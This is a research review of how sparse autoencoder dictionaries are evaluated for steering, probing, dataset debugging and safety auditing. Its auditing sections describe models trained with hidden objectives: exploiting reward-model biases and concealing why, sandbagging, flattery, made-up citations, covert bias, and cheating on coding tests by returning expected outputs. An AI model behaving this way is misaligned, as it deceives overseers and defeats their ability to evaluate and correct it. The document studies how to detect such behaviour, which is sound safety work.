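Later studies suggest that AxBench underestimated SAE steering because it used the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that make the model produce certain words. In one example, a latent activates on the word "primary", and steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", and steering moderately with it produces a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

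To find latents of the second kind, they multiply each latent's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then push the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and calculate

output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without the push

where p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The "hair" latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent almost 0. Few latents both respond to their words and promote them.

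Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench's concepts using only SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and about 0.6 for LoRA. But when Arad and colleagues reran the experiment without filtering, their scores were also higher than Wu and colleagues' SAE scores, at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over the published score therefore did not come from choosing better latents.

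The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent fails the threshold, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include those concepts. The dictionary doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of these missing concepts. In a separate random sample, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how well each latent's firing predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best matches per forum after some filtering. On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, though still below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that good labels account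 for much of the result.

However, the LoRA result comes from AxBench's concepts, and the new concepts seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The better evidence is that prompting's lead in expressing the concept mostly disappeared with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a kind of controlled damage to the model and expect prompting to remain the practical choice. They value steering as a check on what a latent means, because a latent that makes a model write about baseball does more than happen to match baseball posts.

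Labels alone may not identify the best latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. It suggests also using latents whose directions are similar to a probe's, because feature splitting may have divided the concept among them.

### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

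In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether autointerp scores predict steering scores. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, covering three models, five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They scored each SAE with SAEBench's autointerp test and measured steering on 100 of its latents with AxBench's method.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

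τ = share of pairs that both scores rank the same way − share they rank in opposite ways

The correlation (τ) between autointerp score and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520, τ was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, that figure could easily be due to chance.

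Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much pushing on each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. For these, τ fell to 0.08, which means the two scores agreed on the order of about 54% of pairs. That is indistinguishable from no relationship. Noise in either score would pull τ towards zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Even so, an autointerp score is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary to steer with.

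The new selection method improves on selection by output score by 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models, an average of about 30%. Wang and colleagues report a larger figure, 52.52%, which is the difference between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which favours the new method if output-score selection was not given the same choice.

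### Ranking dictionaries by what they can do

The 90-SAE study also ranks dictionaries against each other. These are the average steering scores for Gemma-2-9B under each way of choosing latents:

| Design | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.353 |
| Gated | 0.122 | 0.389 | 0.143 |
| JumpReLU | 0.113 | 0.157 | 0.258 |
| ReLU | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
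| TopK | 0.174 | 0.187 | 0.300 |

A different design ranks first in each column. The Gated SAE is best when researchers choose latents by output score and worst when they choose by change in confidence. Wang and colleagues call BatchTopK the most reliable design across the three models, and it ranks first or second in every column of this table. But it came last in Qwen-2.5-3B under output-score selection. Anyone claiming that one design steers better than another therefore needs to specify how the latents were chosen, and ideally to show that the result holds under more than one selection method.

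Probing separates dictionary designs even less clearly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using the SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better when the probes used 16 latents, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In their tests on Gemma Scope, dictionary size hardly mattered, while a higher L0 gave better classifiers.

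The training data made a clearer difference in the harmful-intent experiment. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, some of it formatted as chat, but not on the model's own conversations. When Smith and colleagues trained them further on such conversations, the new dictionaries closed about half the gap to the linear probe. This is useful evidence that the new dictionaries are better for this task than the originals, even though both performed worse than the probe. It also suggests that papers comparing dictionary designs on the same general text may overlook a larger improvement from changing the training data.

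### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tasks start with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so a probe with good labels should do better. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. A dictionary should have the advantage when nobody knows which concept matters, because it lists thousands of candidates.

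They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar. Everyone understands surprise, but an editor may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. In another of their examples, researchers at Anthropic asked how a model writes rhyming couplets. They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it.

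Imperfect latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can have a language model mark every such headline and check the clicks directly. It doesn't matter much if the latent fires on only 60% of those headlines, whereas a detector with the same defect would miss 40% of its targets.

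This reply explains the negative results well, but Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after those results had appeared, so it still needs to be tested. Checking hypotheses afterwards can rule out false ones, but it can't show researchers an important concept that they missed because the dictionary has no latent for it. Such omissions matter more to an auditor than to a social scientist, who can still publish the patterns that were found.

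### Finding faults in datasets

Dataset debugging is a direct test of discovery, since the person looking for a fault doesn't know what it is. One of the 113 probing tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. It also fired on some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, and many of these contained errors. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels.

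An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels led to the same discovery. The latent was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the SAE had learned it without seeing CoLA's labels. On the whole test set, the two were about equally accurate.

In another task, telling whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, a latent that fires mainly on full stops had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. Again, the researchers could find the fault with a simpler method. They ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

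The simpler method takes a few more steps, whereas many published dictionaries come with searchable descriptions. A dictionary can also show several faults separately, while a probe combines everything it has learned into one direction. Smith and colleagues add that someone can use a small open model's dictionary to inspect a dataset before training a larger model on it. These advantages save effort, but nobody has yet measured how much time they save.

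### Generating hypotheses about text

The evidence for discovery is stronger when the task is to explain a pattern across many documents. HypotheSAEs, a method published in 2025, works in three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out:

1. An SAE turns each document into a short list of active latents.
2. A statistical model picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. It can also take account of other variables the researcher wants to hold fixed.
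3. A language model compares documents that activate each chosen latent with documents that don't, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

Peng and colleagues, who developed HypotheSAEs, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It also did better than the same procedure without the SAE, so the dictionary itself contributed to the improvement. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* follows the same approach and reports that the signs it found in AI-written text make strong classifiers.

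Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a dictionary with about 65,000 latents to the outputs of other models. To compare two collections of text, they counted how many documents in each activated a given latent, then looked at the latents with the largest differences. They found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 asks about ambiguities more often than nine other models do. In Tulu-3's training data, they found that maths problems in a certain format came with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and they confirmed that the model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

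They also ran a test with a known answer, hiding ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations. A language model asked to read the texts and list surprising correlations found them in some runs but missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that generating hypotheses with language models alone costs two to eight times as much as their SAE-based method. The saving is largest when comparing many models, because the SAE has to process each model's texts only once. With many models, people, or at least a language-model judge, could also confirm more of the SAE's hypotheses, but in comparisons between two models the simpler method did about as well. They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger language model might miss fewer of the hidden patterns.

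These studies give a reason to use a dictionary for exploring text, but they don't help anyone choose between dictionaries, because they don't compare SAE designs. Researchers could adapt Jiang and colleagues' hidden combinations to make that comparison. They could hide 50 unusual patterns in a large collection of text and count how many they find with each dictionary, using a language model and a simple statistical method as baselines. If they found 40 with one dictionary and 25 with another, they would have stronger evidence that the first helps with unknown concepts, even if the second had the higher probing score.

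## Whether dictionaries help auditors

None of these tasks involves a model that conceals its behaviour, which is the case a safety auditor most needs to handle. Researchers study that case with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can measure how much a tool such as a feature dictionary improves the investigators' success, which is called uplift.

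### Human teams

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The training material included invented research documents about 52 things that such graders supposedly reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes and ending answers with film recommendations. The model learned to do these things even when they didn't suit the question, and further training taught it to hide the reason.

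Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not identify it.

An SAE let a team see which latents were active when the model replied, then read the texts that activated those latents most, which could lead them to the invented documents. But a team could also find the documents without a dictionary, by searching the training data for texts about reward models. The game suggests that access to weights and data helps, but it doesn't separate the SAE's contribution from the data's. A dictionary could matter more to outside auditors, who often have no training data to search.

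The SAE in this game also had an unusual advantage, because its training data included the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a standard SAE trained without those documents. They looked at the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies. One of these latents also fired on the invented documents and where the model recommended films, urged people to vote or added needless decimal places.

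In the original Llama, however, this latent fired mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. A description based on ordinary text would probably be "technical content", which would give an auditor little reason to look further. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with the rebuilt model, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team.

### Agents in place of people

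People who have learned the answer can't play again, so games with human players produce few results. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers had a language-model agent play the same game many times. The agent could chat with the model being audited, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools.

The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers also ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling makes success easier, since just four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time.

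The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning. But they had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The result also concerns a single hidden objective, so it is weak evidence of how often a dictionary would help with others.

Auditors may not use a dictionary if training it takes too much time and effort. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators looking for models that deliberately underperform on tests skipped SAEs for this reason, since they would have had to train one for each model. The researchers later tried SAEs on two of the models and remained divided on whether the SAEs would have helped.

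### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the agent approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, one for each pairing of two kinds of training data with two kinds of training against confession. The data were either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or invented documents that describe it.

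The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language-model judge matched any of them to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

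The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed report. To produce it, the researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then removed latents about grammar or formatting, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent read descriptions of the remaining latents but couldn't run the SAE on its own prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire had made the SAE for the original Llama, so the SAE may have had no latent for a concept that the later training introduced.

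With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target, and they raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or change the model's activations did worse. On the easiest kind of model, the five tools of this type averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The SAE, however, gave little benefit on any kind of model. One of the five, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

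The SAE did make a clear difference in one case. The hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The report listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

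If the SAE made no difference, 9 successes would split this unevenly in its favour only about once in 130 times. But such a split could have appeared in any of 56 models, so the split alone could still be luck. The way the agent followed the latents to the answer is better evidence that the SAE helped.

Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to 14 successes in 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to decide how strictly to filter the SAE's output. The SAE tool's result on this model may therefore overstate how well it would work on a new one.

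### Why agents miss what a tool shows

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, a language model read the output and guessed the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on these tests often did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

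One cause was that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never tried it. In other cases, agents relied on a tool too much. Agents that read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and they missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have revealed.

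Auditors who use a dictionary can also find it hard to turn a list of descriptions into the right hypothesis. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE tool listed a latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", and anyone who already knows about the cheating can see the connection. Without that knowledge, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

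Autointerp and probing scores don't measure this step, so a dictionary could improve on both without making a hidden behaviour any easier to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. If it does, differences between dictionaries that don't matter to today's agents could start to matter.

### How the behaviour was planted

Success rates in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

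These differences could partly reflect how often each model showed its behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by adjusting its seven training methods so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The study trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters.

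The results still varied widely with the training method, and no method was consistently the easiest to investigate. One of the seven methods mixed the planted examples into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. This is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and it often made the behaviour harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the answers of the altered ones. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these new models, compared with 41.1% on models that had learned it directly.

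Planting a behaviour by training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. A tool may do well in an auditing game by detecting these traces, then fail on a flaw that developed gradually. Planting can also have unintended effects. An error in the training data made some early AuditBench models write the user's next message, so Sheshadri and colleagues retrained those models and repeated their experiments.

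Szablewski and colleagues also tested an SAE, using 12 altered versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B. They ran each model on 50 prompts unrelated to its behaviour and took up to 150 latents whose activity had risen most compared with the original model. A judge then counted how many of the latents' descriptions related to the behaviour. Some descriptions will match by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise level by applying each judge to models with a different behaviour.

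Only one of the 12 models scored above the noise level, at 0.062 against 0.057. The noise level was an estimate of the score that 95% of unrelated models would stay below. Even if the SAE revealed nothing, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of 12 independent models would exceed it. All five submarine models scored above the noise level when the prompts were about military matters, but an auditor would need to suspect the topic already to choose such prompts.

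Szablewski and colleagues tested one dictionary with 16,384 latents on very small models, and they limit their conclusions accordingly. But if the ranking of tools can change with the training method, as their wider result suggests, the ranking of dictionaries may change too, so a trial should include several ways of planting each behaviour.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied surprising behaviours of unaltered models instead of planted ones. They found these behaviours mostly in responses to prompts from real conversations, and tried to explain them by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code actually returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",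 the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names were the cause.

Their automated system, CHIVE, produced 1,294 test claims about Gemma, each stating that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

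In some conditions, this predictor could also make up to five requests to a tool. With the SAE, each request returned descriptions of the 15 strongest latents at up to 32 tokens of the predictor's choice. The other tools were an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation vector. The table shows each predictor's AUC for telling true claims from false ones:

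| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They also varied the number of requests and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but still found no improvement from the tools.

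The tools did influence the predictors. With the SAE, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones. In roughly three-quarters of these changes, it switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. That answer is right for a false claim and wrong for a true one, so the gains and losses tended to cancel out.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that CHIVE differs from auditing games in where the cause is. In an auditing game, a planted behaviour can stand out because it shows up as an active concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. In CHIVE, the causes are parts of the prompt, so the predictor can already read them. A list of active latents may include both "parameter names" and "range of a function" without showing that one led to the other.

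The test has limits as evidence about auditing. The predictors could only read activations, so they couldn't switch off a latent to see what changed. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and more complex behaviour such as deceiving a grader may have clearer representations. In CHIVE, someone has already noticed the behaviour and the task is to find its cause, whereas an auditor may want a dictionary to reveal the behaviour in the first place.

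Karvonen and colleagues respond that it is easy to guess causes well without a tool. They described four puzzling behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, leaving out the causes that other researchers had reported finding with a natural-language autoencoder. For each behaviour, both models named the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The models may have known about one of the four, the rhyme planning mentioned earlier, from training. The experiment suggests that a dictionary adds little when someone can describe the problem, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary can reveal a problem that nobody has noticed.

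### Uses without a known answer

Developers already use these tools in real safety assessments. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe using interpretability tools to look for things a model doesn't state openly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, these included signs that the model had recognised a test or was thinking about how a grader would score it. There is no independent way to check such findings, and Anthropic presents most of them with caution.

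Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool added. They also note that statements like "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior" often imply that the model would have acted differently without that knowledge. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and confirming them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

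In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other situations. They compared the activity of latents before and after the training and found one that they associated with a "toxic persona". Steering the model's activations along this latent's direction made its answers more misaligned, and steering the opposite way made them less so.

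This is stronger evidence than a description, because it shows that the direction can affect the behaviour. But the researchers already knew that the model behaved badly and which training had caused it. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts the training changed, so the study can't show what the SAE missed or whether a different dictionary would have missed less.

### Whether any metric predicts audit success

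All these trials compare a dictionary with other tools or with no tool. AuditBench used one SAE throughout. Karvonen and colleagues used two, but on different models, so the results can't show which SAE was better. No published trial appears to have given auditors different dictionaries for the same models and measured how often the auditors succeeded.

Nobody has shown that reconstruction error, autointerp scores, SAEBench results or any other metric predicts whether a dictionary will help an auditor. Some of them may, but there is no direct evidence for the claim that a dictionary is better for safety auditing because it scores higher on one of these metrics.

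The closest comparison comes from detecting AI-written text, which is a classification task with labels rather than a search for unknown behaviour. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for an original language model with SAEs for a fine-tuned version of it. On average, the SAEs for the fine-tuned model had much lower L0 and lower reconstruction error, but the SAEs for the original model were far better at detecting AI-written text. Anyone choosing by these usual metrics would have picked the set that was worse at detection. However, the models differed as well as the dictionaries, so the fine-tuned model's activations may have been less useful for the task.

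### How large a trial would need to be

AuditBench gives a basis for estimating how many runs a comparison of dictionaries would take. If two dictionaries are equally useful, the difference between their measured success rates will stay within this margin 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs with each dictionary. With p = 0.355 and n = 896, the margin is 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. A real difference of exactly that size would exceed the margin only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would need to be about 6.3 points.

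This calculation treats the runs as independent, but 16 runs on the same model aren't 16 separate tests of a dictionary. If one dictionary happens to have a good latent for that model's behaviour, it has the advantage in all 16. To draw conclusions about other models, researchers also need to allow for the way the difference varies between models:

margin = 1.96 × √(τ²/m + 2p(1 − p)/n)

Here m is the number of models and τ is the standard deviation of the true difference from one model to another. Suppose τ is 15 points. With 56 models, the margin rises from 4.4 to 5.9 points. Extra runs on the same models can't bring it below 3.9 points, because they shrink only the second term. If the difference depends mainly on the behaviour, the 56 models are equivalent to about 14 independent models, and the margin is about 9 points. Adding new behaviours would therefore reduce the margin more than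 repeating runs on the old ones.

Differences between dictionaries may also be small. The SAE in AuditBench gave little benefit overall, so replacing it with a slightly better one might change the success rate by only one or two percentage points. Even if the runs were independent, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability would take about 9,000 runs for each dictionary. AuditBench used 11,648 runs across all 13 set-ups.

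Testing whether a metric predicts audit success requires more than two dictionaries. With ten, the rank correlation between metric scores and audit success would have to be about 0.65 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. Running ten dictionaries and a set-up with no dictionary 896 times each would take 9,856 runs, slightly fewer than in AuditBench. A group that can run AuditBench could therefore run this trial, but it would detect a relationship only if the dictionaries differed substantially in how much they helped auditors.

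Researchers could start with a smaller pilot, using models on which a dictionary is already known to help, such as the one with the hidden bias against AI regulation. If agents succeeded in 50% of runs with one dictionary and 25% with another, about 55 runs with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A result from one model wouldn't show which dictionary is better in general, but it could help test whether changing the dictionary affects an agent's success at all, before researchers do thousands of runs.

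## How metric choice has shaped what papers report

Audit results don't rank one dictionary above another, so researchers presenting a new one have to choose other evidence for it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a dictionary's latents with the model's own neurons to find out whether the dictionary was worth training at all. Most later papers compare one SAE design with another.

The table covers seven papers and releases from 2024 to 2026. The two most recent are a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, from He and colleagues, and *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training penalty against splitting and absorption.

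| Work | Headline claim | Main evidence | L0 tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE (2024) | Equal reconstruction with half as many active latents | Loss recovered, human ratings | Up to about 100 in the smallest model | ReLU SAEs |
| TopK SAE (2024) | Better frontier, and dictionaries of up to 16 million latents | MSE, delta loss, probes, explanations, effects on output | 128 in the main comparison, up to 512 elsewhere | Other SAEs, single activation coordinates |
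| JumpReLU SAE (2024) | Best reconstruction at a given L0, with no loss of interpretability | Delta loss, FVU, human ratings, autointerp | Near 20, 75 and 150 for the human ratings | Gated and TopK SAEs |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Open dictionaries for every layer of two models | Delta loss, FVU | Several levels at each site | Other SAEs, transcoders |
| Matryoshka SAE (2025) | Less absorption for slightly worse reconstruction | Absorption, probing, concept erasure, reconstruction | 40 in the comparison described earlier | Other SAEs |
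| C²R (2026) | Less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction | SAEBench metrics | 60 to 120 | Other SAEs |
| Qwen3 dictionaries (2026) | Open dictionaries for three chat models | Delta loss, explained variance, one steering task | 80 and 160 | No steering, a random latent |

Few of these papers report repeated training runs. Jin and colleagues are the exception, with five seeds at an L0 of 100. The Gated SAE paper, the JumpReLU paper, *Gemma Scope* and the Qwen3 release don't report any. In the conference checklist for the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that error bars on the frontier plots would have been "computationally prohibitive", and suggest judging the noise from how smooth the curves are. Each point on a curve is a separate training run, so jaggedness does reveal noise, but a design that was better tuned could still have an advantage at every point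 on a smooth curve.

### Winning on the frontier

Most of the design papers from 2024 lead with reconstruction at a given L0. The JumpReLU paper has "Improving Reconstruction Fidelity" in its title. Bussmann and colleagues report that their BatchTopK SAE consistently reconstructs better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU.

Much of this progress came from making the training objective match the measure that papers plotted. The early ReLU SAEs penalised the sum of the activations, while researchers judged them by L0. The Gated SAE narrowed the gap by limiting what the penalty affected. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then closed it in the JumpReLU paper by training on

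loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The two terms of this loss are the two quantities on a plot of reconstruction error against L0. A good position on that plot therefore shows that training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the dictionary is good in other ways.

The gains did involve real changes to the dictionaries. In one experiment, the Gated SAE paper froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and corrected only the strengths of its latents. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The rest must have come from choices of direction and of when latents fire that were better for reconstruction.

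These researchers made frontier results their headline claims even though they knew the frontier had limits. Gao and colleagues wrote in the TopK paper that improving the frontier was not the end goal, and the JumpReLU paper warns that its metrics may not track what makes an SAE useful. *Gemma Scope* says there is no consensus on a reliable metric.

### Interpretability as a side condition

The Gated and JumpReLU papers treat interpretability as a property to preserve, and both conclude that their new designs' latents are about as interpretable as those of older designs. As described earlier, the blinded ratings behind that conclusion were too few to rule out a real difference. Claiming an improvement requires a large study, which a team has little reason to run if it only wants to claim that its design is no worse.

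The JumpReLU paper also reports a drawback that its human raters were unlikely to see. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, or at most 78 latents. But if 78 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, about 8 of them would be active on an average token. The raters saw 135 randomly chosen JumpReLU latents, so the chance that they saw even one of these frequently firing latents was less than 10%.

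Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that removing these latents might move JumpReLU's frontier back towards the Gated SAE's. If so, JumpReLU's lead in reconstruction depends partly on latents that people find hard to interpret, and neither the frontier plot nor an average rating would show this.

### Wider tests before SAEBench

Researchers were already using other measures before the first version of SAEBench appeared in December 2024. The board-game and name-prediction tests date from that year, and so do the extra tests in the TopK paper. In one of those, Gao and colleagues switched off a single latent and checked how widely the effect spread over the model's predictions. They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few outputs. If c₁ to c_N are the changes in N output scores, after subtracting the median change, the measure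 is

share affected = (|c₁| + … + |c_N|)² / (N × (c₁² + … + c_N²))

With four outputs, changes of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 16/(4 × 16) = 25%, because one output in four changed. Changes of 1, 1, −1 and −1 give 16/(4 × 4) = 100%. In GPT-2, latents scored 10–14%, while single coordinates of the activation vector scored about 60%, close to what random changes would give. Comparing latents with coordinates gives some evidence about whether dictionaries are worth using, which comparing SAE designs with each other can't do.

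The same paper shows that the choice of L0 can improve results on one metric while worsening them on another. Raising L0 improved results on this measure and on the search for known concepts, but made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns. Both improvements reversed at an L0 of 512, close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A team that tests only sparse dictionaries will therefore tend to get good results for explanations and worse ones for concept detection.

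SAEBench put many such tests into one package. Jin and colleagues used its code, so its influence on their paper is documented. The broader claim that SAEBench caused the field to use a wider range of tests is based mainly on timing, but the 2024 papers show the change had already begun.

### How a metric keeps its place

The frontier between sparsity and reconstruction stayed central partly because it costs little to measure. The JumpReLU paper measured both on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all, with no labels or raters. Cost also affected how Gao and colleagues tested explanations. They worried about descriptions that are too broad, such as "stop" for a latent that fires only after "don't" or "can't". Checking for this with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper program that describes latents as short token patterns. They acknowledge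 that it can capture only very simple patterns.

Researchers also use the frontier to make less visible choices, such as which settings to use when training an SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a lower momentum setting in the optimiser gave slightly better frontier curves. *Gemma Scope* describes choosing the width of the approximate slope used in training because it gave a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Researchers would probably have rejected a setting that gave clearer latents but slightly worse reconstruction.

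Trying many settings also inflates the best score. If five settings are equally good and their scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will average about 1.2σ above their true level, or about 1.9σ with 20 settings. A new design tried at 20 settings will therefore tend to outscore an equally good older design tried at only one.

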